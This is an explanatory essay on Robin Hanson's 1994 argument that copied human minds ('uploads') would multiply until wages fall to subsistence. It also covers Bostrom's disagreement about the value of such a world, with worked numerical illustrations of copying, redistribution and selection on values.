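# Copied minds at subsistence wages: Robin Hanson's upload economies and the dispute over their value

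## Uploads, subsistence wages and the 1990s setting

An upload is a working software model of a particular human brain, close enough to the original that it behaves as that person would. Nobody has made one. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) asked what would happen to work and population if uploads became possible. He argued that they would copy themselves until wages fell close to the cost of keeping a copy running. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) built on that economics in *The Future of Human Evolution* and argued that such competition could end in a world with nothing of value in it. Hanson thought most lives in an upload economy would be worth living, and he described such an economy in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. The two men's views on the economics are fairly close, but they disagree about how good the result would be.

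### What an upload is

Hanson imagined researchers first learning to recognise small units in the brain (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) and to model how each unit changes state in response to its neighbours. They would then take a real brain apart, record every unit with its state and connections, and run the whole model on a computer. Hanson argued that if the models of the units are good enough, the whole should behave in the same general way as the brain, though not in every detail. He compared this to porting a program to a new kind of machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if she knows the language it is written in.

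The comparison matters because Hanson's scenario depends on his assumption that uploads arrive before anyone can write human-level artificial intelligence from scratch, so employers still need human minds.

Bostrom gave a more concrete procedure: freeze a brain, slice it, scan the slices, and use image-processing software to rebuild a map of the neurons and the strengths of their connections. In *After Life*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1989) described a gentler method, in which a robot surgeon models a conscious patient's brain one thin layer at a time. The patient holds a button that switches the model in and out, and the surgeon removes the tissue only when the patient can feel no difference.

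Hanson did not try to settle whether an upload would feel anything. He noted that it would act as if it did, and that many people would therefore believe it did. His argument about wages holds either way, because an employer who buys legal work is paying for the work. But any claim that uploads' lives are good or bad for them requires an answer to whether they feel anything.

Copying also complicates the ordinary idea of a person. Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, held that a person is a pattern and a process, whatever material carries it. On his view, two copies are one person at the instant of copying and gradually become two as their experiences differ. Erasing one immediately therefore destroys nobody, though it would be murder after a year of separate life. People who reject this view will see many more deaths in an upload economy than Moravec would.

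The economically important difference between a copy and a child is how soon each can work. Bostrom pointed out that a couple can produce about one child a year, and a newborn takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. Someone must also raise the child and train it for a trade. A technician copies an upload by reading out the state of its brain and writing that state into new hardware while the original keeps running. The copy starts as an adult with all the original's skills, so a copied contract lawyer could take a client the same day.

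The pace of population growth would therefore depend on how fast factories could make hardware, who would pay for it, and whether anyone prevented the copying, rather than on biology. Bostrom thought an upload population might double in days or less. A copy also starts with all of its original's values, whereas a child takes on its parents' values only in part.

### Malthus's argument

The political economist Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834) argued that rising wages undo themselves. The argument has three steps:

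1. Workers' income rises above subsistence, meaning the income that just covers a worker's upkeep.
2. Better-fed families have more surviving children, and the population grows.
3. The extra workers compete for employment and drive wages back down.

Economists say a population is in a Malthusian equilibrium when its income has settled at or near subsistence. Subsistence income covers food, clothing and shelter for a human, and would cover mainly hardware, energy, cooling and communication for an upload. Malthus was less gloomy than his reputation suggests. Bostrom quotes the 1803 second edition of Malthus's essay on population, in which he called the prospects "far from being entirely disheartening".

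Rich countries have not behaved this way for about two hundred years. Average income is total output divided by population, so it rises whenever output grows faster than population. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* says the modern world economy doubles about every fifteen years, or grows a little under 5 percent a year. World population has never doubled that quickly.

Bostrom thought Malthus had not yet been proved right because human reproduction is slow and most people do not want as many children as they could support. He regarded both as features of the present period that could pass, and Bostrom (2009) wrote that if society could somehow freeze in its present state, Malthus would eventually turn out to be right. Hanson was more hopeful about ordinary humans, at least for a while. He noted that larger populations seem to produce new knowledge faster, which raises output, so we cannot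 tell from theory alone whether income per head will rise or fall. He also expected economic growth to keep accelerating until it outran the fastest rate at which people can have babies. From then on, income per head would have to rise until someone built artificial wombs or raw materials or new discoveries began to run out.

Uploads can be copied, so slow reproduction would no longer limit population growth. Suppose an upload and all its copies doubled in number once a month, far more slowly than Bostrom thought possible. After a year there would be 4,096 of them, while the economy, at the modern rate, would have grown by about 5 percent. So many new workers might make the economy grow much faster, but its growth rate would have to rise enormously to match theirs.

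Reluctance to multiply could also slow the growth in uploads, since most people who uploaded themselves might make few or no copies. Hanson and Bostrom both thought this reluctance would not last, because selection would favor those who made many.

### How selection acts on preferences

Natural selection acts on preferences as well as on physical traits such as a thicker coat or a longer beak. Preferences affect how many descendants an animal or a person leaves, so where children inherit them, by genes or by upbringing, selection can spread a preference without anyone intending it. People who want large families have more children than people who don't, some of those children also want large families, and the preference becomes more common.

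Present-day humans are not at the end of any such process. Bostrom remarked that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would probably do best to donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but hardly anyone lives that way. People have inherited desires for sex and for raising children, which produced many descendants before contraception but produce fewer now. Bostrom expected that, given time in a stable world, people would evolve a direct desire for descendants, or perhaps an instinctive dislike of birth control, though cultural change might have the same effect sooner.

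Hanson drew a general version of the claim from a 1990 paper by the economists Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart. If a species can inherit values, then over enough generations those values should come to favour the largest population its technology can sustain. On this view, the falling populations of some European countries are a temporary aberration, caused by values that formed in a different environment.

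Hanson and Bostrom both illustrate the point with the Hutterites, an Anabaptist religious group in North America. Hanson reported that Hutterite families had averaged nine children for a century. Bostrom also gave a figure of nine births per woman, citing a 1953 study by Eaton and Mayer, and explained that Hutterites oppose birth control and regard high fertility as a divine blessing. The figure is old, but the argument doesn't depend on it still being true. The example shows that a shared belief can keep a group's fertility far above its neighbours' for generations.

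A group that makes up 1 percent of a population could grow to nearly half of it in three generations if its couples had nine children each, all other couples had two, and every child kept to the parents' way of life. The group would grow 4.5-fold each generation while the rest of the population stayed the same size.

Real children often leave the group they were born into, though Bostrom mentions that the Hutterites had grown despite high rates of defection. With nine children per couple, a group can grow as long as more than two in nine stay. Defection is still the obvious weak point in the argument, because people pick up values from teachers, friends and television as well as from parents. A high-fertility group may lose children to the surrounding culture as fast as it produces them.

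Hanson answered that parents can also pass on openness to outside influence. Families whose children resist the surrounding culture will keep more of them, so he found it hard to see how human values could withstand Darwinian pressure over a long enough period. This seems right about the direction of change, but the argument gives little indication of its speed. Hanson conceded that the process is slow among ordinary humans, and the world currently changes faster than selection can track.

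Uploads largely remove the weak point. A copy starts with the same mind as its original, and therefore the same values, and a generation can be as short as the time it takes to buy the hardware. An upload keen to make copies produces others equally keen. If even a few people start out keen to copy themselves, the reluctance of everyone else may do little to limit the population.

### The Extropians

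Hanson's article came out in *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow had started in 1988. They coined the title to mean the opposite of entropy. An e-mail discussion list followed in 1991, according to the Extropy Institute, which the two men founded. People in the movement called themselves Extropians and expected technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human mind. Max More's principles included "boundless expansion" and "spontaneous order", and the movement was at first strongly libertarian. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* names Hanson among the more thoughtful regulars of those years. *The Tomorrow People*, a 1995 cover story on the movement in the British newspaper the Observer, called him "chief among the thinkers" in the magazine.

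The article's first readers already took uploading seriously, so Hanson could cover feasibility in a few paragraphs and move on to wages. They were also used to thinking about markets and evolution together. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* recommends ten basic books, including Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, Julian Simon's *The Ultimate Resource* (which Hanson cites on population and knowledge) and Moravec's *Mind Children*. It also holds that progress requires people to let selection take place. A reader with that outlook would be less alarmed than most by an economy in which selection determines which minds become common.

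Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) had already described programs and transferred human minds living side by side in a vast computer network, selling their labour for memory and processing time. Those who earned too little would shrink and disappear, or merge with others. The essay compared a human mind, dragging a simulated body, to a person in a deep-sea diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To keep up, the mind would replace one part of itself after another until it was no longer human in any sense. *Extropy* ran the essay in March 1993, a year before Hanson's.

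Moravec (1988), in *Harvard Doesn't Publish Science Fiction*, argued that even people who had conquered death would face a dilemma, because in the long run "survival requires change in directions not of your own choosing". New competitors keep appearing in every niche, and the standard for staying alive keeps rising. An immortal who refuses to change is eventually beaten, while one who does change becomes something else bit by bit. Death therefore differs from long survival mainly in being abrupt. Moravec concluded that it makes no ultimate difference whether machines carry on human heritage by themselves or together with copied people, since competition would shape both into the same thing. He recommended embracing the change, but admitted that doing so would speed the erosion of what people now are.

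In May 2000, Hanson quoted this passage in the list message *Re: Moravec article available* (2000) and said he especially liked it. Hal Finney, another regular on the list, objected that some species have hardly changed in hundreds of millions of years. The choice might then be to adapt or stagnate, with room somewhere for creatures that refuse to change. Hanson replied (2000) that very few of the species alive 400 million years ago still exist, so the odds of finding such a comfortable niche may be poor. His point about the odds is fair, at least where nobody is protecting the niche. Bostrom later asked in his paper whether people could protect one on purpose.

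Moravec also commented on drafts of Hanson's 1994 article, as did the novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 had predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly afterwards. The others Hanson thanked were Stuart Card, Hal Finney, Daniel Green, Josh Storrs Hall, Nancy Lebovitz, Max More, Jay Prime Positive, Mike Price, Marc Ringuette and Nick Szabo. Bostrom, who moved in a related circle, founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce in 1998, partly to give such ideas a more academic footing. He thanked Hanson for comments on his own paper.

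The main works appeared over twenty-two years:

- **1994:** *Extropy* published Hanson's *If Uploads Come First*.
- **1998:** Hanson wrote two further models, one of an economy with machine workers and one, *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, of colonists competing for unclaimed space.
- **2001:** Bostrom circulated a draft of *The Future of Human Evolution* in May, then left it half-written, by his own account in a message that Wilson (2004), in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, quotes.
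- **2004:** Bostrom finished the paper and published it in a collection of essays on death.
- **2014:** Bostrom returned to the economics of copied minds in his book *Superintelligence*.
- **2016:** Hanson published *The Age of Em*, "em" being his later word for an upload.

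## The contract lawyer who copies herself: why wages fall

### Why employers would still need people

Uploads would multiply only if someone wanted to hire them, so Hanson's argument depends on their arriving before human-level AI. He expected computers to match the human brain's power well before anyone knew how to program them to be as intelligent. He based this on his impression from nine years of AI research, and noted that many AI researchers disagreed.

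As long as that gap lasts, human labour keeps its value. Hanson meant that an economy's output would fall by a substantial fraction if it used much less human labour. He had in mind a standard model in which output is a power of labour times a power of other capital. If the exponent on labour is two-thirds, for example, losing half of all workers would cut output by about 37 percent. Better tools can make each worker far more productive without changing that figure, provided the tools do little without a person to use them.

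Most people would therefore still work for a living, however rich they were by today's standards, and most wealth would be people's ability to earn wages. Loyal human-level AI would end this. Hanson compared having such AI to owning a hundred slaves, each as skilled as their owner, which would leave hardly any reason to work except pleasure.

### The lawyer's decision

Hanson's main example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. He supposes that she doesn't care whether more people like her exist, and that someone else offers to pay for a copy. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, while the copy would start with none of these.

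She might agree if she thinks the copy would have a life worth living, meaning one better for the copy than never having existed. The copy would live on its wages, plus interest on any money it started with. If this income is enough for such a life, she has no reason to refuse.

The copy could even start in debt. If wages are well above its minimum, a lender can pay for its new brain and body and be repaid from its earnings. Hanson thought the loan could come from the original or anyone else, and might be more like a joint investment, with the lender sharing the risk.

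Suppose, using invented figures, that the hardware costs $20,000 and the lender wants $2,000 a year for it. Energy, cooling and communication cost $5,000 a year, and the copy needs another $3,000 a year to find life worthwhile, so its minimum income is $10,000. If contract lawyers earn $100,000, the copy has $90,000 a year to spare and the lender takes little risk. Neither the lawyer nor her copy needs savings, so poverty would not slow the copying.

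A real upload would care whether she had copies. She might like the company and dislike the competition for work. Hanson included these feelings in the minimum expected income at which an upload would be willing to make a copy. Some uploads would refuse at any income.

Those refusals do little to hold wages up. Willing uploads keep copying themselves as long as the wage is above their minimum, and each copy has the same skills and minimum and can make copies of its own. The wage for contract lawyers therefore falls to about the lowest that any of these uploads will accept. Many of the old lawyers lose their jobs even though there are more contract lawyers than before, and a large share of the new ones are copies of the same woman.

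Hanson said "even a few" willing uploads would be enough, and explained in a footnote that he meant too many to conspire to keep their wages high.

### A worked illustration

How many lawyers there would be depends on how much more legal work clients buy when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from Hanson. A thousand lawyers earn $100,000 each, and some uploads will make copies at any wage above $10,000. If the elasticity is the same at every wage, the number of lawyers whom clients hire is

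1,000 × (100,000 ÷ wage)^elasticity.

Copying stops when one more lawyer would push the wage below $10,000.

| | Before copying | After, elasticity 2 | After, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly wage | $100,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Number of lawyers | 1,000 | 100,000 | about 3,162 |
| Total wage bill | $100 million | $1 billion | about $32 million |
| Clients' yearly gain | none | $900 million | about $137 million |

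Each lawyer earns a tenth of the old wage in both cases. But all lawyers together earn ten times as much as before if the elasticity is 2, and less than a third as much if it is 0.5.

The last row shows why Hanson could claim that total wealth rises while wages fall. Clients save $90 million a year on work they were already buying, which is money the old lawyers lose. The rest of the clients' gain ($810 million in one case, about $47 million in the other) is new, because it comes from work that used to be too expensive to commission. So the gains exceed the losses even where the wage bill shrinks by two-thirds, though the example includes no way for the old lawyers to share in those gains.

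Hanson defined total wealth as the market value of all capital, including everyone's ability to earn. With an elasticity of 0.5, the combined earning power of contract lawyers falls. Total wealth can then rise only if other capital, such as the firms that buy legal work, gains more value than the lawyers lose.

Empirical estimates of the elasticity are mostly low. Lichter, Peichl and Siegloch (2015) pooled 1,334 estimates from 151 studies in *The own-wage elasticity of labor demand*. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes their working paper's preferred figure, about 0.25, in *Labor Demand Elasticity* on Bet On It. At that elasticity, copying would stop at roughly 1,780 lawyers, with a wage bill of about $18 million.

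I wouldn't carry the figure over to uploads, though.

That figure holds output constant, so it measures how far firms swap workers for other inputs and leaves out the extra work clients would buy at a lower price. The studies also cover ordinary wage differences, not a fall of 90 percent. Nobody knows whether contracts at a tenth of the price would have three times as many buyers or a hundred times as many.

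### From one trade to all of them

When only lawyers multiply, their wages fall partly because the rest of the economy stays the same size. If every kind of worker multiplied, along with buildings and tools, each worker would have as much equipment as before and many more customers.

The economist Philip Trammell writes in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that robots able to do any human job act like an increase in population. If doubling both labour and capital doubles output, a larger population with proportionally more capital earns the same wage as a smaller one. He argues that people who reason from a single job to the whole economy unknowingly assume that each extra worker adds less than the last.

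Wages can still fall in his model if workers are cheap to make compared with the equipment they use, because investors then put their money into more workers and less equipment. Suppose uploads replace the robots and capital earns a third of all income. In Trammell's formula, the wage then varies with the cube root of the capital needed to make one worker. If a copy needs a hundredth of the capital that would leave wages unchanged, the wage drops to a little over a fifth of its old level, and the return on capital rises about 21-fold.

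Wages would fall further if land, energy or raw materials ran short. Trammell thinks this effect is weak near today's conditions, since only a small share of income goes to natural resources, but an upload population that doubled every month would soon change those conditions. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, adds that copies would bid up the price of computer hardware until it met the falling wage, so uploads could reach subsistence partly because subsistence had become more expensive.

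Hanson's conclusion that wages would fall for humans and uploads in general seems right if copies are cheap and multiply faster than everything else, but the lawyer example is not enough to establish it.

### What would slow the process

Hanson expected the labour market to take time to absorb uploads. Every job is a little different, and people learn most of what they need by watching and working with colleagues. An upload running at many times human speed could get through the textbooks quickly, but it would at first work with ordinary humans and manage physical processes that ran at human speeds. Faster hardware might not be worth its cost until uploads formed communities that all ran at the same fast pace.

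Early uploads would also lack ordinary bodies, so Hanson thought janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. In some trades, no upload would be trained at first. Investors could still pay for a copy to learn the trade if the wage was high enough to repay them. Spread over many copies, the cost would be small. Training that costs $1 million comes to $10 each for 100,000 copies. Hanson made the same point in Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans*, where he said that training one good lawyer could give you a billion.

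The copies in a lineage think alike, which could hurt them in work that depends on new ideas, but Hanson thought it might help them in contract law. A client who has been happy with one copy has good reason to trust the next, so a large lineage could build a reputation faster than separate lawyers.

Most of these obstacles only delay the fall in wages, but a lineage that limits its own copying could change where wages end up. Hanson compared trained uploads to software, which sells for more than the cost of making another copy because the developer has to recover the cost of writing it. He suggested that some lineages would decide centrally how many copies to make, instead of letting each copy decide for itself.

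In the illustration with an elasticity of 2, a lineage that faced no rivals would earn the most by stopping at 25,000 copies and charging $20,000 for each. Its members would then share $250 million a year above their minimum incomes. But if another lineage would work for $12,000, the first could not charge much more.

Shulman argued that a lineage with stable shared values could avoid excess copying without help from the courts. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that keeping values the same across a large group is expensive, and that property rights and contracts would achieve most of the same benefits more cheaply. A copy could agree to the terms of its life before anyone created it. Either method might keep a lineage's members from undercutting one another, but a rival lineage could still undercut them.

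### How ordinary people could gain

Hanson expected many voters to want uploading or copying banned. He thought that without a world government, a ban would only delay uploading or copying until another country went ahead. He argued that it was possible instead to make almost everyone better off, because total wealth would rise.

Hanson's plan was for people to own a bit of everything. Most people who did not upload could stop working and still get richer if they held similar proportions of each kind of asset, including shares in firms that lent to uploads, and if a large enough part of uploads' wages went to repaying those loans. The investment income would more than make up for the wages they lost. Hanson advised his readers to spread their savings across mutual funds, real estate and other assets, and to save more if they couldn't diversify.

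In the illustration, lenders earn $2,000 a year on each copy's $20,000 of hardware. At that rate, a displaced lawyer would need $1 million invested to replace a $100,000 salary. With an elasticity of 0.5, all the copies' hardware is worth about $63 million and earns about $6 million a year, so the thousand displaced lawyers could not replace their incomes even if they owned all of it. They would also need a share of gains elsewhere in the economy. A much higher return on capital, as in Trammell's model, would reduce the savings they need, but someone with no savings would still get nothing.

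The bioethicist James Hughes pressed this point when Hanson and Hughes (2006) debated the essay by e-mail. He asked Hanson to consider the scenario from the position of the billions who live on a few dollars a day, and asked whether he meant to give everyone in the world mutual fund shares. Hughes wanted a basic income guarantee. Hanson answered that economists usually start with a lightly regulated case because it is simpler to analyse, and that he had not meant to rule out redistribution. That is a fair defence of the forecast, but it doesn't support the claim that most people would gain, which depends on who owns what at the start.

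Hanson proposed that people whose main asset is their ability to work be allowed to trade part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. This would work as insurance only if they sold early, because once buyers expected uploads to push wages down, they would pay very little for a share of anyone's future earnings. Hanson also foresaw that people might choose not to diversify and later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

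Even people with savings might hold the wrong assets. Hanson (2000) argued on the Extropians' e-mail list that uploading would become profitable well before most individuals could afford it, so companies would create most of the first uploads and get a head start in filling jobs. The largest profits might go to whoever owned those companies. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), an essay about advanced AI, points to the industrial revolution, when factory owners started with much less wealth than the old landowners but soon overtook them. But Hanson claimed only that ordinary people could be richer than before, and a landowner could fall behind the factory owners and still be richer than his grandfather.

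The plan also depends on property rights surviving the change. Caplan, writing on Econlib about intelligent machines, agreed with Hanson that wages would fall to subsistence and that humans would still consume far more, because they would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots. *Superintelligence 17*, a summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, similarly predicts that human owners of capital will become very wealthy if regulation is light and property is well protected.

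Lenders would also need laws that let them treat one copy differently because of what another had done. A copy might default on a loan and leave the rest of its lineage free to borrow again. Hanson suggested that lenders could refuse any upload whose lineage included a deliberate defaulter, or could lend to the lineage as a whole.

### Taxing copies

Hanson thought that if voters forced politicians to act, the politicians should tax uploads and copies and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. Wealth would grow more slowly than with no tax, but faster than with no uploads. He admitted in a footnote that if each copy counts as a person, this was "a tax on the poor, paid to the relatively rich".

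In the lawyer example, a tax would not reduce what each copy takes home, because the copies already earn the least they will accept. A tax of $2,000 a year on each copy would raise the wage to $12,000, and clients would hire fewer copies. The tax would bring in about $139 million if the elasticity of demand were 2, which is more than the old lawyers had lost, but less than $6 million if it were 0.5. In that case, raising $90 million would take a tax of $90,000 per copy, which would return the price of a lawyer to $100,000 and cancel the clients' gains. A tax on clients' incomes would then work better, because the clients are the ones who gain.

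*Em Redistribution*, which Hanson wrote while finishing *The Age of Em*, points out that a typical upload would have less money than the poorest human, so a government that simply applied the usual rule of moving income from rich to poor would take from humans and give to uploads. It would also tend to move money from the descendants of people few employers wanted to copy to the large lineages of people many employers wanted to copy. When Hughes said he wanted transfers from rich to poor, Hanson asked whether he meant poor individuals, poor lineages, or people who were poor relative to what they needed to live. Hughes admitted that he didn't know whether to treat a lineage as one very rich individual or as a huge number of poor ones.

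Enforcement would be hard if the tax were large compared with the cost of running a copy. Hanson gave an example about minimum wages that applies equally to taxes. Suppose an upload costs $1 a year to run but the minimum wage is $100. An upload who needs 10,000 workers can pay $1 million a year, or secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers. His copies are unlikely to report him. To stop this, officials might have to inspect every computer capable of running an upload, and every country would have to enforce the rules. Hughes agreed that this would require global governance.

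### Delay and integration

Hanson also argued against slowing the technology down. If hardware became very cheap before the first upload existed, the earliest uploads could run fast and gain a lot of experience before anyone else joined them. Copies of a few dozen people might then fill almost every job. Starting sooner, while hardware was expensive, would give later uploads a better chance and make the change less sudden. This argument concerns equality among people who want to be copied, and a delay could still help those who don't by giving them more time to acquire other assets.

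The plan would fail if uploads stopped paying their debts and seized what humans owned. Hanson compared this fear to asking what would happen if short people rose up one night and killed all the tall people. They don't, he said, because they live among tall people and have tall friends, and because nobody could be sure which group would be attacked next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he wanted uploads to live and work with ordinary humans and to borrow, lend and trade through the same institutions. He warned against banishing them to space or the seas, treating them as property, or taxing them especially heavily. The warning about taxes limits how high his own tax could be.

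The comparison with height leaves out the fact that copies would owe humans a large part of their wages and outnumber them a thousand to one. Hanson accepted that the rule of one vote per person might need substantial changes, and suggested that large lineages would have obvious candidates to represent them in legislatures. If every copy could vote, the lawyer's 100,000 copies could vote to cancel their loans. Giving each lineage a single vote would make humans' investments safer, but most of the population would then have almost no say in the laws that required them to repay.

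## Which minds get copied: selection for cheap and willing workers

The contract lawyer stopped making copies of herself when the wage reached $10,000 a year, because she would not make one for less. That wage covered $7,000 for hardware, energy, cooling and communication, plus the $3,000 she thought a copy needed to find life worthwhile. Hanson called this kind of stopping point a values limit, meaning that copying ends because almost no capable upload thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage.

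The other possible stopping point is a subsistence limit. Hanson defined this as the point where a lower standard of living would make an upload so much less productive that its earnings would no longer cover even that lower standard. If $1,000 of the lawyer's $3,000 pays for rest, and she would lose more than $1,000 in fees without it, then rest is as much a part of subsistence as electricity, and her subsistence limit is $8,000. The remaining $2,000 buys things she merely likes.

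### Why values would not hold the line

Hanson accepted that if values stayed as they are now, they would stop the copying first. Few people who would make productive uploads are willing to work at subsistence. But a few exceptions are enough to change the outcome. If another equally able lawyer is content with $8,000, he keeps making copies after the first lawyer stops at $10,000, and the wage falls to $8,000. Her copies must then live on savings, accept less than they think life requires, or shut down.

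Selection favours ability as well as modest wants, because clients compare what uploads charge for the same amount of work. Hanson noted that he was counting wages per product, not per hour. An upload who wants $12,000 a year but does 50% more work than the others costs a client $8,000 for a normal year's work, so she competes equally with an upload who works at the normal rate for $8,000 a year.

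Hanson concluded that Darwinian evolution, "this time asexual", would catch up with a changing world and again become a powerful force in human history, because copies inherit values exactly and can multiply fast.

### Lenders and the supply of unusual minds

Lenders would speed up this selection because they would not have to wait for markets to sort the willing from the unwilling. At a wage of $10,000, the first lawyer's copy could pay a lender $2,000 a year on $20,000 of hardware, a return of 10 percent. The second lawyer's copy needs $5,000 for running costs and $1,000 for rest, so it could pay up to $4,000, a return of 20 percent. It could also keep up smaller payments if the wage fell. Hanson expected investors to search for "the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values", since they would have the best chance of repaying. He told readers who hoped to be copied to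 ask themselves how much they valued life when it was hard and alien, whether they could learn many new skills quickly, and whether they got along with people like themselves.

Exact inheritance also limits the argument, because selection needs differences and perfect copies have none. Hanson recognized this. He thought the dominant values would soon be those of the few early uploads willing to work for the least money, and that values could then evolve only as fast as they drifted with age or adjusted to extreme circumstances. If no early upload will work for less than $9,000, and experience never changes their minds, copying stops once wages fall to $9,000. That could easily happen if the first uploads are only a few dozen people.

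Experience would probably change some of them. Hanson pointed out that an investor could start a thousand identical copies of one mind, try a different crude treatment on each, such as the equivalent of psychoactive drugs or even torture, and make further copies only of the one that turned out most useful. He did not advocate such experiments but thought someone would carry them out if they worked.

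Hanson suspected they would be unnecessary, because ordinary human values are varied and flexible enough. As evidence he claimed, without citing a study, that identical twins who live together differ more than twins who grow up apart. He inferred that members of a million-copy lineage would try even harder to be different, including in their values, and that some would come to suit jobs their original would have refused. But wanting to stand out from one's siblings is very different from wanting to live on less. The reruns are a stronger reason to expect change, because an investor who makes enough attempts needs only one copy that has shifted slightly in the right direction, and can then start again from that copy.

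Backups would help investors keep the willing workers they had found. Hanson thought uploads might go mad or lose the ability to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. If so, investors would train copies from backups saved at a younger age. If a copy grew demanding, a lender could likewise replace it with a backup from before the change.

### What pays over the long run

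At first, minds get copied because they are willing to work for little. Over many rounds of copying, Hanson expected selection to favour whatever gave a copy lineage (all the copies descended from one original) the highest long-run return on its investments, which include new copies, new skills and leisure. Because uploads can pay directly for new copies, the lineage whose wealth grows fastest can eventually buy the most.

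In a hypothetical example that is not Hanson's, two lineages start with equal wealth and earn 10 percent per period. One reinvests everything. The other spends a tenth of its return on leisure that adds nothing to its output, so its wealth grows by 9 percent per period.

| Periods | Frugal lineage's wealth | Leisured lineage's wealth | Leisured lineage's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
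| 100 | about 13,800 | about 5,500 | 29% |
| 250 | about 22 billion | about 2.3 billion | 9% |
| 500 | about 5 × 10²⁰ | about 5 × 10¹⁸ | 1% |

The leisured lineage's wealth grows in every period, but at the end it is only about 1 percent of the total. No real economy could grow this much without running out of materials, but the shares depend only on the gap between the two growth rates. Hanson advised people who did not want to be copied widely to get used to the idea of leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

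Leisure survives if it raises productivity enough to cover its cost. In the illustration, it would have to raise the lineage's return from 10 percent to about 11.1 percent, because nine-tenths of 11.1 is 10. A holiday that prevents a breakdown might easily do that. Hanson therefore expected uploads to give up "frills", meaning consumption that does not contribute enough to long-run productivity, but not to become as poor as possible. Most of what people now enjoy probably falls between a necessary rest and a frill, and his argument does not establish how much of it uploads would give up.

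Uploads who are reluctant to copy themselves fall behind for the same reason as the leisured lineage. Those who copy themselves recklessly, because they like the idea of having many copies, also lose in the end. If a lineage keeps twice as many copies as the frugal one for the same wealth, but trains them badly and earns 8 percent per period instead of 10, the frugal lineage catches up in number of copies after about 38 periods and then overtakes it.

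Reckless reproduction may succeed in human populations. Collins, Baer and Weber (2016), in *Evolutionary Biology in Economics*, describe a simulated population in which some parents put all their resources into having many children and none into education. In a rich society these parents have the evolutionary advantage, and as they multiply they could halt technological progress and return everyone to Malthusian conditions. Unlike uploads, human parents can have children without first earning the price of a new worker. Hanson's prediction that reckless copying loses depends on copies being expensive enough for wealth to limit their number, and on nobody else paying for them.

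### Death, risk and children

Hanson expected attitudes to death to change too. He imagined a project in which a new copy might earn a great deal but would probably fail, run out of money and face eviction from its brain and body. Many people would refuse because they would regard that as dying. Others might compare it to being too drunk to remember a party, because they would lose only their experiences since the last copy was made. He expected evolution to favor the second attitude.

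Made-up figures show how much the attitude could be worth. A venture costs $20,000 and has one chance in five of returning $200,000. A lineage that can accept eighty evictions might start a hundred of these ventures for $2 million and expect about $4 million back, while one that regards each eviction as a death would forgo the expected $2 million profit.

This works only if the ventures succeed or fail separately. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, show why with a simple case. Suppose each member of a population has a 90 percent chance of surviving each period. If members survive or die independently, the population can keep growing as long as it has enough births. If a single draw each period decides whether everyone survives or everyone dies, the population is certain to die out eventually, even though each member's chance of surviving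 any one period is still 90 percent.

Shared risks slow growth even when they kill nobody. A lineage whose wealth doubles in good periods and falls to 40 percent in bad ones, with both equally likely, gains 20 percent per period on average. But one good period followed by one bad one leaves it with 80 percent of what it had, a loss of about 11 percent per period. A lineage would face many shared risks because copies have the same skills and much the same judgement. For example, a slump in contract law would hit every member of a lineage of 100,000 contract lawyers at once.

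Hanson concluded in a footnote that evolution should favour values roughly logarithmic in the returns from short independent periods. Someone with logarithmic values dislikes losing half her wealth as much as she would like doubling it. Uploads with such values could be casual about losing one copy and still be very careful with the fortune of the whole lineage.

Hanson thought the wish for children might be the hardest value to change, because it is so ingrained. Early uploads probably could not have children, since nobody would know how to build a baby's brain from scratch or model how a child's brain develops. Later uploads could, but children would be a poor investment. A child might see things in a new way, but adult uploads could offer new perspectives far more cheaply. An upload who spent a tenth of its return on raising children would lose ground just as the leisured lineage does.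 On this argument, the wish for children would fade even if no upload stopped loving children, because those who act on the wish would become a smaller and smaller share of the population.

### Hansson and Stuart's model

Hanson's view that values evolve towards growth is based on *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart 1990). The paper models natural selection among people with different preferences, in an economy on a steady growth path where population is not fixed in advance. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximise biological fitness given the available resources, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain.

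The model also predicts how much people save. Selection favours those who act as if they were maximising the undiscounted sum of well-being per head in their own and all future generations. They therefore save at the golden rule rate, which *Natural selection and saving* (Collins, 2013) explains as the rate that gives the highest steady level of consumption across generations. Saving less leaves descendants with too little capital, while saving more uses so much output to maintain capital that too little is left to consume.

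One of the main assumptions in Hansson and Stuart's argument is that consumption corresponds to fitness, so that people who maximise consumption over the generations also leave the most descendants. Collins (2011), in *Consumption and fitness*, finds this reasonable over the very long term but notes that most people in developed countries now consume much more than biology can justify. Collins and colleagues add that Hansson and Stuart never said how people divide their resources between consumption and reproduction. This division matters a great deal for uploads, because spending on frills produces no copies. In Hanson's version, selection maximises the wealth available for copying, which avoids the problem.

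The other assumption is that savers keep what they save and can pass it on. Collins points out that violence may prevent a habit of saving from evolving. Among uploads, too, if thieves, defaulting borrowers or tax collectors could take most of a lineage's wealth, selection might favour spending it quickly, or skill at taking wealth from others.

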